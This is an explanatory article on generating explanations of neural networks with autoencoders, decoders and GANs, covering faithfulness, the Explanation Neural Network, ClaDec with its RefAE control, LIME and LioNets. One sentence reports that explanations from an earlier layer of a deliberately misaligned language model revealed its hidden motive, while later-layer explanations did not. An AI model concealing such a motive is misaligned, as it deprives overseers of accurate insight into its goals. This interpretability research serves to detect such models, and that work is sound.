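# Generating explanations of neural networks with autoencoders, decoders and generative adversarial networks

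## What a generated explanation is and what would make it faithful

A generated explanation is an image, a set of concepts or a passage of text that one neural network produces to explain another. Researchers normally freeze the weights of the network being explained, called the model under study, and then train a second network, the explainer, on what the first one computes. They developed these methods for image classifiers in the mid-2010s and have since extended them to large language models. Most of the methods use an autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN), or a part of one.

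People want such methods because nobody can read a trained network the way a programmer reads code. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways to explain networks that read medical scans. It lists this opacity among the reasons hospitals have been slow to adopt these networks, although they match or outperform clinicians on many tasks.

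### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. An image classifier turns the pixel values of a picture into one raw score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, such as "heron" or "sparrow". A last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The list a layer produces for a particular input is that layer's *activation*. It is a vector, often with thousands of entries, and a person can't tell what it means by looking at it.

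A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer produces a separate vector for every token, so an activation is identified by its layer and its token. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, write the activation for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as $h_i^{\ell}$. This vector can hold much more than the meaning of its token, because the model mixes in information from the text before it. In the phrase "the capital of the state that contains Dallas", the activation at "Dallas" may carry something about Texas, although the word Texas isn't in the text.

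### How an autoencoder learns

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into a copy of the input. All the information must pass through a bottleneck between the two. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that designers restrict the code, traditionally by making it smaller than the input, because a network with a code as large as the input could simply copy it. For example, a picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and an autoencoder with a bottleneck of 32 must find 32 numbers from which its decoder can redraw the picture.

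Training needs no labels. With $f$ for the encoder and $g$ for the decoder, the quantity to minimise is the squared reconstruction error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

The error is the squared difference between the original and the copy, summed over all positions and averaged over the training data. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the encoder and decoder, measures this error, and shifts the weights of both slightly in the direction that lowers it.

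The *latent space* is the space of all codes the bottleneck can hold. The decoder turns every point in it into a picture, including points that no training example maps to, so one can change a code slightly and see how the picture changes.

Squared error matters for explanations because, when several different outputs would be equally right, their average has the lowest expected error. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) shows this in a network that predicted the next frame in a video of a moving head. The head could have moved to any of several slightly different positions, and the network produced their average, in which the eyes were blurred and the ears had almost vanished.

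Explainers adapt these networks in several ways. The data may be the activations of the model under study instead of images. Often the explainer is only a decoder, because the model under study has already encoded the image and the explainer only has to turn that code back into an image. In a natural language autoencoder, which is designed for language models, the code between the encoder and decoder is ordinary text.

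### How a GAN learns

A *generative adversarial network* consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator takes a list of random numbers $z$, a point in its latent space, and turns it into a sample such as an image. The discriminator receives either a real image from the training set or one of the generator's products, and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, who introduced the method with colleagues in 2014, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) gives the objective in this form, with $G$ for the generator and $D$ for the discriminator:

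$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images, and the second is an average over generated images. Both average the logarithm of a probability, so neither can exceed 0. The first term approaches 0 when the discriminator rates real images as almost certainly real, and the second when it rates generated images as almost certainly fake. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum of the two terms and the generator's weights to lower it. The generator does not affect the first term, so it can lower the sum only by producing images that the discriminator rates as real.

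Each training step draws a batch of real images and a batch of random $z$ values, then updates both networks at once. If both have enough capacity, the game has an equilibrium at which the generator's images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. Goodfellow notes that reaching this equilibrium is harder than minimising a single error. He also notes that, with this formula, the generator receives almost no signal on how to improve when the discriminator rejects its images with high confidence. One common remedy is to train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

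A plain GAN learns what realistic images look like, and its training objective does not include the classifier being studied. To get an explanation from the GAN, a researcher has to add something that ties its output to that classifier.

### Two jobs for an explainer

An explainer can decode an internal state, taking an activation and returning something a person can inspect, such as an image or a sentence. It can also generate an altered input that changes the prediction. A *counterfactual* image is a version of the original, ideally changed as little as possible, for which the model under study gives a different answer. For example, a chest X-ray that the classifier rates as diseased could be redrawn until the classifier rates it as healthy. Salahuddin and colleagues describe two ways of making counterfactual images, with a GAN or by shifting the code in an autoencoder's latent space and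 decoding the result.

Descriptions of decoding often place the explainer "after the model's output", which usually means the output of some layer and only sometimes the final prediction. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), a generator rebuilds pictures from several layers of the classifier AlexNet, from the fifth convolutional layer to the last layer. Even the predicted class probabilities turned out to contain surprisingly rich information about the picture. The decoders in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) start from the logits. For language models, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, mostly read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They found that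 the choice of layer mattered. On one deliberately misaligned model, explanations from a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the model's hidden motive, but explanations from the later layer did not.

A heatmap, the best-known kind of explanation for image classifiers, colours the pixels of the original picture according to how much they counted towards the prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more than others. They do not show what the network detected in the highlighted region or how that region contributed to the prediction.

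### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

Suppose a classifier separates water birds from land birds. In its training photographs, nearly every water bird was in front of a lake or the sea, and the classifier has learned to rely only on the water in the background. For a photograph of a duck, an explainer produces a picture with the beak in sharp focus, or the sentence "the broad, flat beak marks this as a water bird". An ornithologist would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful, because pasting the duck into a forest flips the prediction, while giving it a sparrow's beak does not. An explanation that pointed to the water would be faithful, though many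 readers would think the explainer had made a mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Reference answers written by people are also unsuitable, since they describe what the model should have done, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well. They single out text generators that learn from human-written explanations, because this training rewards plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

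They also argue against calling a method simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation loses information by simplifying, and for any method someone will find inputs on which the explanation doesn't match the model. They find it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. How to measure this is still unsettled, because researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly and must rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

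### What an explanation can be faithful to

A whole reasoning process is hard for an explanation to match, and many generated explanations are meant to match less. They may be faithful to the information in an activation, the features that drive the prediction, or the steps of the computation.

The information in an activation is whatever one could recover from the vector. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) distinguishes what information a network's output preserves from how the network obtained that output. A middle layer of the water-bird classifier may well contain the shape of the beak, even if no later layer uses it. In that case, a decoder that draws the beak from that layer correctly shows what the activation contains, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the beak decided the prediction.

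A feature drives the prediction if changing it would change the classifier's answer. In the example, that feature is the water. Counterfactual images are meant to reveal such features. An image that replaced the lake with trees and left the duck unchanged would identify the right feature, but it would not show how the classifier gets from blue pixels to "water bird".

Evidence about the steps of the computation has to come from inside the network. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If Texas had not been an intermediate step, the swap should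 not have had that effect. Some doubt remains because the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model.

Work on turning activations into text usually claims only the first kind of faithfulness, which concerns information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each claim in a text is true of the activation and explicitly sets aside the later computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise describe their texts as readouts of what an activation encodes at one point, which cannot reveal the algorithms a model uses. A good reconstruction can make even this kind of faithfulness seem easier to establish than it is because, as Šekrst and Geld argue, a text can contain enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a library shelf mark is enough to find the right book but does not describe the plot.

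### What the explainer adds

The central difficulty with all these methods is that the explainer is itself a trained network that has learned what images or sentences look like. It needs this learned information because many different pictures produce nearly the same activation, and something has to determine which one it generates. A matching picture can also be found by adjusting pixels directly, but it won't look natural without a prior, which is a constraint that favours natural images. Earlier methods used a prior written by hand, while the decoder in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) learns one from its training pictures.

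The explainer fills in whatever the activation leaves open. Goodfellow points out that programs that enlarge a small photograph into a sharp one have to add information that the small photograph didn't contain. That is the purpose in photo editing, but in an explanation it can supply content that the model under study never had. Suppose the last layers of the water-bird classifier have discarded all information about the beak. A decoder trained on photographs of birds will probably draw one anyway, because the birds in its training set had beaks. If the decoder was trained with squared error alone, the beak might come out as a smudge, which would at least give the reader a reason to doubt it. A decoder trained with an added GAN objective tends to draw the beak sharply.

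The same thing happens with text. Li and colleagues give the example of asking a verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations, which country a person named Alice comes from. The verbalizer may find the country in the activations, or it may recover only the name and answer from what it has itself learned about Alice. In their experiments with the model Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained to read activations scored 0.64 on average over six kinds of factual question, such as the currency of a country. The same language model also scored 0.64 when given the original text and no activations. These questions therefore cannot show whether the verbalizer took its answers from the activations or from its own knowledge. In tests where the researchers made sure the verbalizer knew things that the model under study did not, it fabricated answers from its own knowledge.

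Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. They contrast it with simple linear tools, such as probes (small classifiers that each read one property from an activation), which presumably have less capacity to do this. However, those tools may miss information that the activation stores nonlinearly, which a full language model might be able to read.

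## Attaching an autoencoder or a decoder to an image classifier

To explain an image classifier with a decoder, a researcher freezes the classifier and trains a new network on the activations of one of the classifier's layers. In 2017, Zhongang Qi, Saeed Khorram and Fuxin Li proposed the Explanation Neural Network, which compresses an activation into a few numbers, each meant to represent a concept. In 2020, Johannes Schneider and Michalis Vlachos proposed ClaDec (short for "classifier-decoder"), which reconstructs the input image from the activation. Both designs build on earlier attempts to work backwards from a network's activations to its input.

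### Inverting image features

Inverting a layer means finding a picture that would produce a given activation. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the classifier's activation matches the target. According to the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), this is slow because every picture needs its own run of gradient computations. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a decoder once, after which each picture takes a single pass through it. Their method also needs no gradients from the features it inverts, so it works on older, hand-designed image descriptors that don't provide them.

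The decoder $g$ receives an activation $h$ and learns to return the picture $x$ that produced it, with the smallest possible squared error. As with the blurred video frames, the best answer when many pictures share an activation is their average:

$$g^*(h) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid h]$$

If a layer gives the same activation for 100 photographs of handbags, 70 with short handles and 30 with long ones, the best decoder draws a long handle at 30 per cent strength for every bag. According to *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, this is why the decoders of 2015 recovered the colours and rough positions of objects but blurred the rest. That paper added a GAN discriminator to sharpen the output. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) instead used a model that assigns probabilities to whole images, so it can sample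 several candidate images for one activation to show where they differ.

A picture obtained by inversion is hard to use as an explanation. It may show many details that are irrelevant to the prediction, and if a detail is missing, either the classifier or the decoder could have lost it. The Explanation Neural Network addresses the first problem, and ClaDec addresses the second.

### The Explanation Neural Network

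Qi, Khorram and Li attach an encoder to one layer of the frozen classifier. Suppose the layer has 4,096 entries and the encoder turns them into five numbers. The aim is that these five numbers should be enough to recover the classifier's prediction, and that each should correspond to something a person can recognise in the picture. The training method, which they call a Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder, minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

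$$L = L_{\text{faithful}} + \beta\, L_{\text{sparse}} + \eta\, L_{\text{pull}}$$

The faithfulness loss compares the classifier's score for a class with a score computed from the five numbers alone. The target is the classifier's prediction, even when it is wrong, so the loss penalizes an encoder that recovers the correct label from a misclassified photograph.

Minimizing this loss alone can produce a useless explanation. The class score alone is enough to recover the prediction perfectly, so the encoder could compute that score and copy it into all five of its outputs. A reader would learn only that the classifier labels the bird a heron because its heron score is high.

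The sparse reconstruction loss ties the five numbers to the contents of the layer. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original activation from them, as in an ordinary autoencoder, but the penalty allows large errors in some entries if others are rebuilt well. It does this with a logarithm, which grows more slowly as the error grows. Suppose two entries of an activation each have a squared error of 1. Their total squared error is 2, the same as if one entry were perfect and the other had a squared error of 2. Under the penalty $\log(1 + r)$, where $r$ is the squared error of an entry, the total is 1.39 in the first case and 1.10 in the second. Training therefore favours a decoder that rebuilds one entry accurately and the other poorly.

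The autoencoder deliberately leaves part of the activation unreconstructed. The classifier uses the same layer for all its classes, so much of the activation is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a heron. If the five numbers had to reconstruct all 4,096 entries as well as possible, they would encode whatever varies most from picture to picture, such as overall brightness. The sparse penalty means they can mainly encode entries that also help to recover the prediction.

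Even so, the five numbers might all track the same thing. The pull-away term discourages this. Let $c_i$ be the list of values that concept $i$ takes over a batch of pictures, and let $K$ be the number of concepts. The term is the average squared cosine of the angle between each pair of lists:

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(\frac{c_i \cdot c_j}{\lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert c_j\rVert}\right)^2$$

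It equals 1 when all the concepts rise and fall in proportion, and 0 when the lists are at right angles.

The method shows each concept as a heatmap by tracing the concept's number back through the encoder and the classifier to the pixels. The usual methods give a single heatmap for the whole prediction. Here, one heatmap might cover the bird's neck and another the reeds behind it. Training doesn't name the concepts, so a name such as "long neck" is the reader's interpretation. Qi, Khorram and Li tested the explanations on people and reported that they worked better than single heatmaps and helped with a difficult classification task.

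Recovering the prediction is a stricter requirement than a good reconstruction, but it does not prove that the classifier uses these concepts. In the water-bird example, the beak nearly always agrees with the background in the training photographs, so an encoder that picked up the beak could recover the classifier's score almost as well as one that picked up the water. The error would appear only in unusual pictures, such as a duck in a forest, where the beak would still indicate "water bird" but the classifier would predict "land bird". Tests of such a network should therefore measure how well it recovers predictions on pictures that break the usual associations.

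### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

*Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) returns to the simpler method of reconstructing the whole image. It uses the classifier, up to a chosen layer, as the encoder of an autoencoder and trains only a decoder. Because the classifier stays frozen, generating explanations can't change its predictions. *Embedded Encoder-Decoder in Convolutional Networks Towards Explainable AI* (Tavanaei, 2020) instead builds the encoder-decoder into the classifier and trains them together, which can change the predictions.

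Schneider and Vlachos's main addition is a control, a second autoencoder called RefAE with exactly the same architecture as ClaDec. Its encoder has the same layers as the classifier but is trained with its decoder only to reproduce pictures. The explanation consists of the original picture, the RefAE copy and the ClaDec picture. Suppose ClaDec turns a striped handbag into a plain grey one. The classifier may have discarded the stripes, or the decoder may be unable to draw them. If the RefAE copy has lost the stripes too, their absence from the ClaDec picture is not evidence about the classifier. If RefAE reproduces them, the difference comes from what the classifier learned.

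Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, an extended version of the work, use a linear example to show why the two pictures should differ. Let the encoder $E$ reduce each input $x$ to one number and let the decoder $R$ expand it again. RefAE chooses both to minimise

$$\lVert x - R\,E\,x \rVert^2$$

The best choice is to store the position along the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. In ClaDec, $E$ must come from the model under study, and only $R$ can be chosen. If the model uses a different direction, ClaDec reproduces that direction well and the rest poorly.

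Suppose handbag pictures differ in brightness, with a variance of 9, and in handle length, with a variance of 1, and that the two are unrelated. RefAE stores only brightness, so it loses the handle length and has an average error of 1. A model that recognises handbags by their handles stores only handle length. The ClaDec decoder for this model draws the handle correctly but at average brightness, so its average error is 9. The ClaDec picture is a much worse copy, but only it shows what the model relies on.

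### What the pictures showed

Schneider and Vlachos tested the method on two small convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-10, using three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100). *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* reports, as the 2020 version did, that ClaDec tends to replace specific objects with more generic ones and to make the picture smoother. The averaging formula predicts this, because when a layer no longer distinguishes between two handbags, the decoder draws something between them.

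In the handbag pictures decoded from the last layer, RefAE kept the grey tones of the original and ClaDec did not, so the tones were apparently irrelevant to the classifier. Neither picture kept the fine texture. Schneider and Vlachos say that concepts missing from a ClaDec picture are not relevant, but their control, RefAE, doesn't support this for texture. A decoder trained on pixel error can leave out fine detail because this adds little to the error, even if the activation contains the detail and the classifier uses it.

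Decoding several layers in turn can show where a mistake arises. In one example, the network misclassified a handwritten 9 as a 7. The picture decoded from the third-to-last layer still looked like a 9, although its loop was not quite closed. The gap was wider in the picture from the next layer, and the picture from the last layer was clearly a 7.

A photograph of a Black girl from CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret. In the decoder's pictures, her hair changed to a more common style between the fourth and third layers from the end, her skin colour changed in the following layer, and the last picture showed a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier doesn't use less common looks, such as fluffy hair, to identify a person. However, the last layer supplies only 100 class scores, and if these indicate "woman", the decoder will draw the average of the training pictures that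 produce such scores. The skin colour in the final picture may therefore reflect the training photographs rather than what the classifier represents. RefAE does not rule this out, because its encoder produces a code designed for reconstructing pictures, which leaves its decoder with less to fill in.

### Measuring whether the pictures carry the right information

To measure this, Schneider and Vlachos train two new classifiers with the same architecture, one on RefAE copies and the other on ClaDec pictures. They reason that a faithful explanation of a good classifier should preserve what the task requires, so the network trained on ClaDec pictures should be more accurate, even though those pictures are poorer copies. The table gives the results for ResNet-10 on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs.

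| Layer, counted from the output | Reconstruction error, ClaDec | Reconstruction error, RefAE | Accuracy of new classifier, ClaDec | Accuracy of new classifier, RefAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| 2nd from last | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| 3rd from last | 0.014 | 0.001 | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| 4th from last | 0.015 | 0.002 | 60.7% | 59.2% |
| 5th from last | 0.003 | 0.005 | 60.4% | 60.5% |

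At the second layer from the end, the ClaDec pictures have a far larger error but still give an advantage of 7 percentage points. The advantage shrinks closer to the input, where the classifier has discarded little and the two kinds of picture look much alike. The advantage is similar for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, at 5 to 7 points in all four layers before the last. On the easier datasets, the differences are mostly below 1 point.

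At the last layer the result reverses, except on MNIST, where ClaDec stays ahead. It falls 12 points behind for ResNet-10 and 5 points behind for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, and about 1 point behind for both networks on Fashion-MNIST. Schneider and Vlachos attribute the reversal to the blurry, prototypical pictures decoded from the last layer. The classifier's mistakes probably also contribute. Its last layer mainly encodes the predicted class, so when it misclassifies a 9 as a 7, the decoder draws a 7, and the new classifier has to learn that this picture is a 9. Such errors are rare on MNIST, where the original classifiers exceed 99 per cent accuracy, but common on CIFAR-100.

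If that is the reason, ClaDec scores lower on this test for doing something a faithful explanation should do. The test measures how much information the pictures contain about the correct label, which matches the model's behaviour only to the extent that the model is right. A more direct test would pass each decoded picture back through the original classifier and count how often it assigns the same label as it did to the original image, whether or not that label is correct.

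Much of the accuracy does not come from training the original classifier. Schneider and Vlachos decoded a classifier with random weights, which was right 10 per cent of the time, and a new classifier trained on the decoded pictures still reached 85.0 per cent. Random layers preserve much of a picture because random projections tend to keep different inputs apart. After the original classifier had trained for 64 epochs (passes through its training data), the figure rose to 89.5 per cent, so training accounts for about 4.5 points. An accuracy near 90 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a faithful explanation. The comparison with RefAE is more informative here, since ClaDec was 3.6 points behind it before training and 0.6 points ahead afterwards.

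Reconstruction error was 5.4 for the untrained classifier, rose to 6.6 after four epochs of training and fell to 6.1 after 64. RefAE's error stayed near 3.3 throughout. Learning to classify seems to destroy some information that random weights keep, and longer training restores only part of it. Because the error was lowest for the untrained classifier, a low reconstruction error can't show that a decoder has captured what the classifier learned.

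### Adding the classifier's own loss

A decoder trained on pixel error alone aims at resemblance, and the classifier affects the picture only through the activation. Schneider and Vlachos give it more influence by running the decoded picture $\hat{x}$ through the frozen classifier $C$ and adding the resulting classification loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \alpha\,\text{Loss}(C(\hat{x}), y)$$

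Here $x_i$ is a pixel of the original image, and $y$ is the correct label. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where only resemblance counts, to 1, where only classification counts.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the weight decides between two decoders. Decoder A makes close copies that the classifier often gets wrong, with a reconstruction error of 0.02 and a classification loss of 0.9. Decoder B makes poorer copies that the classifier recognises more easily, with 0.05 and 0.3. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the totals are:

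- A: 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.029
- B: 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.053

Training would prefer A. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the order changes:

- A: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.108
- B: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.075

The two decoders tie at a weight of about 0.048.

With VGG-11, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 increased the reconstruction error only from 7.5 to 8.4, while the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the pictures rose from 88.2 to 90.1 per cent. At 0.999, the error was 25.4 and the accuracy 90.3 per cent. When the reconstruction term was removed, the error rose to 285.5, the accuracy stayed at 90.3 per cent, and people could no longer recognise anything in the pictures. The results for ResNet-10 were similar, with an accuracy of 89.8 per cent at 0, 90.9 per cent at 0.9 and 91.2 per cent at 1.

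Even when the classification loss has a weight of 0.9, the reconstruction loss still matters because the two losses have different scales. One tenth of a reconstruction error of 8.4 adds 0.84 to the total, which is enough to keep the pictures readable. Someone using this method on other images will have to try several weights. Schneider and Vlachos write that raising the weight even slightly above 0 has a strong effect, although 0.9 is the smallest positive weight for which they report results.

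They describe the choice of $\alpha$ as a trade-off between comprehensibility and fidelity, their word for faithfulness. As the weight rises, the handles of the decoded handbags become more alike, and the pictures move towards a standard handbag that the classifier recognises easily. It is less certain that the pictures also become more faithful, because the added loss uses the correct label $y$ and ignores the classifier's prediction for the original picture. For a misclassified 9, the loss rewards the decoder for drawing something the classifier classifies as a 9, which hides the mistake. Replacing $y$ with the classifier's original prediction, as the Explanation Neural Network does in its faithfulness loss, would avoid this.

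The unreadable pictures at $\alpha = 1$ show another weakness of the accuracy test. A decoder can produce patterns that a classifier can use but that mean nothing to people, and these patterns score as high on the test as readable pictures. A researcher who tuned the weight by accuracy alone would have no reason to stop before the pictures became useless.

### Comparison with heatmaps and a test on people

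Schneider and Vlachos tested whether decoding provides more information than heatmaps, which take less computation. They compared ClaDec with GradCAM, a common method that computes a heatmap from the activations and gradients of one layer. They covered part of each picture with a grey square of 12 by 12 pixels, in 16 positions. For ClaDec, they counted a position as relevant if covering it greatly changed the decoded picture. For GradCAM, they added up the heatmap values under the square. They then measured the classifier's accuracy with the most relevant position covered and with the least relevant one covered. A good method should produce a large difference between the two accuracies.

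For the last layer of VGG-11 on Fashion-MNIST, the classifier's accuracy was 78.3 per cent when the square ClaDec identified as most relevant was covered, and 90.7 per cent when the least relevant one was. With GradCAM, accuracy was 85.9 per cent in both cases, because this layer has no spatial extent and the heatmap is uniform. ResNet-10 keeps its spatial layout through more layers, and GradCAM often did better there. At the third layer from the end, on the CIFAR photographs, the difference between the two accuracies was about 10 points for GradCAM and less than half a point for ClaDec.

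ClaDec's measure of relevance can fail completely in early layers. The decoded picture is then almost a copy of the input, including the grey square, so the measure mostly reflects the contrast between the square and what it covers. In a picture of a mouse on a white background, the empty background scored as the most relevant area and the mouse as the least. Schneider and Vlachos regard ClaDec and GradCAM as complementary. GradCAM can show that a girl's face affects a classifier's output, but not whether her skin colour or the shape of her features is responsible. A decoded picture may help to determine this.

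Schneider and Vlachos also asked 59 people, 49 of whom said they did not know what deep learning is, to compare original pictures of clothing with ClaDec versions from the second-to-last layer of VGG-11. Each person described five pairs in their own words. Of the 295 answers, 66 per cent mentioned the overall shape, usually to say it had been preserved, 29 per cent mentioned colour or grey tone, and 24 per cent mentioned pattern or texture. One participant noticed that the patterns and the zip had vanished and concluded that the sweater had become a shirt. The researchers judged 98 per cent of the answers valid.

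This shows that people without training can describe the differences between two pictures, but it gives little evidence that they can draw correct conclusions about the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos did not show participants the RefAE copies, both to avoid overloading beginners and because they had chosen a setting in which the copies were close to the originals. The instructions had also mentioned shape, texture and grey tone as examples. A stricter study would test whether the decoded pictures help people predict how the classifier responds to a new picture.

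### Choosing a layer, a width and a loss

The right layer to decode depends on the question. Layers near the input keep almost all the information in the image, so pictures decoded from them reveal little about the prediction. The last layer is closest to the decision, but most of the picture then has to come from the decoder. In these experiments, the second layer from the end was usually the most useful compromise, since its pictures differed visibly from the RefAE copies and still contained recognisable detail. Finding where a mistake begins requires decoding a series of layers, each with its own decoder and its own reference. The decoders also differ in depth, because activations from later layers need more enlarging. Comparing ClaDec with RefAE at the same layer is therefore safer than comparing reconstruction errors between layers.

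In ClaDec the classifier fixes the width of the bottleneck, unless the researcher decodes only some of a layer's neurons. Schneider and Vlachos tried this with groups containing about 2 per cent of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-11. Each group gave recognisable pictures for some classes and faint mixtures for others. One group produced an overlay of trousers and trainers because its ten or so neurons did not distinguish the two. Pictures decoded from a single neuron allowed only a guess at the class. These pictures help show which classes a group of neurons separates, though other neurons may well carry the same information.

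In an Explanation Neural Network, the designer chooses the number of concepts. Too few may not be enough to recover the prediction, while too many are tiring to inspect and may include some that barely matter. A sensible procedure is to start with a few concepts and add more until the recovered predictions stop improving. The number of concepts does not strictly limit how much information gets through. As Schneider and Vlachos note, a nonlinear encoder could in theory encode a whole picture in one real number. In practice, encoders fall far short of this, but a single concept may still combine several things that a person would want to keep separate.

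Pixel loss is a good first choice for a decoder because it is easy to interpret and blur can indicate that information is missing. A classifier loss is worth adding when the decoded pictures leave out things that seem to matter to the prediction. One can then compare the pictures with and without it, since details that appear only with the added loss may be there just to reduce it. ClaDec needs pictures similar to those the classifier was trained on, but needs labels only if the classification loss is included.

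Setting up an explanation requires roughly the same resources as training the classifier, and the explanation's quality depends heavily on the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 varied classes, even RefAE produced poor copies from the last layers, and only coarse differences in shape and colour were easy to see. A researcher can check for this problem early by training RefAE first. If its copies are unrecognisable, a ClaDec picture from the same layer is unlikely to be worth interpreting.

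## Explaining a single prediction from decoded neighbours

ClaDec's decoder produces pictures for people to look at, but a decoder can also generate training examples for a simpler model. A researcher takes one input, uses the decoder to generate many realistic variants of it, called *neighbours*, and records the classifier's prediction for each. The researcher then fits a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, to those predictions. This model is called a *local surrogate* because it only has to match the classifier near that input. LioNets does this for neural networks that read text or sensor data, and ABELE does it for image classifiers. Both were designed to improve on LIME, which generates neighbours without a decoder.

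### LIME and its neighbours

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an input into parts that a person can recognise: the words of a text, or the superpixels of a picture, which are patches of similar adjoining pixels. LIME deletes random words or greys out random superpixels, and asks the classifier about each result. It then gives every part a weight by minimising

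$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(C(x_i) - w \cdot m_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $C(x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class in question for neighbour $x_i$. The list $m_i$ has a 1 for each part that LIME kept and a 0 for each part it removed, and $w$ is the list of weights. The factor $\pi_i$ is larger for neighbours closer to the original. A part with a large positive weight counts in favour of the class. To keep the explanation short, LIME gives only a few parts nonzero weights.

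The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier that separated messages about atheism from those about Christianity was 94 per cent accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

LIME's weak point is the neighbours it generates. A photograph with grey patches resembles nothing in the training data, and a text with random words missing is rarely a sentence. If LIME greys out the lake behind a duck and the score for "water bird" falls, the cause may be the missing water or the unfamiliar grey block. LIME also only removes parts of the input, so a sentence of six different words has just 2⁶ = 64 possible neighbours, none of which contains a new word.

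*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Akhavan Rahnama and Boström, 2019) tested whether LIME's neighbours could come from the same distribution as real training examples. With samples of 20 or more, the test rejected this for all 717 newsgroup texts and all 188 photographs in the results from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The comparison was harsh because all the neighbours of a text are pieces of that text, while the nearest training texts are different documents. Even natural rewordings would probably have failed. The result confirms that LIME's neighbours are unlike the training data, but not that unnaturalness is the only reason.

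### LioNets

LioNets varies not the input but the activation of the penultimate layer, the last before the output. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2020), in *LioNets*, observe that a small change to the input can cause a large change in this layer. Two inputs that look similar may therefore be far apart in this layer.

LioNets freezes the trained network and trains a decoder to rebuild the input from the penultimate activation. To explain a prediction, it computes the activation and changes one entry at a time, multiplying it by 0, ¼, ½, 2 or 4. The decoder turns each changed activation into an input, and the network assigns a probability to that input. LioNets then fits a linear model to the decoded inputs and their probabilities. Each word's contribution is its weight in the linear model multiplied by its value in the original text.

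Mollas and colleagues used 454 YouTube comments, some containing hate speech, and 5,574 text messages, some of them spam, and discussed one example from each set. For the comment "aliens really, Mexicans are people too", the network gave a hate-speech probability of 0.00208. The word "are" raised this probability according to LioNets but lowered it according to LIME. Deleting the word reduced the probability to 0.00197, consistent with LioNets. A similar test of the word "wife" in a text message also favoured LioNets. Tests of two words with such tiny effects are little evidence that one method is better.

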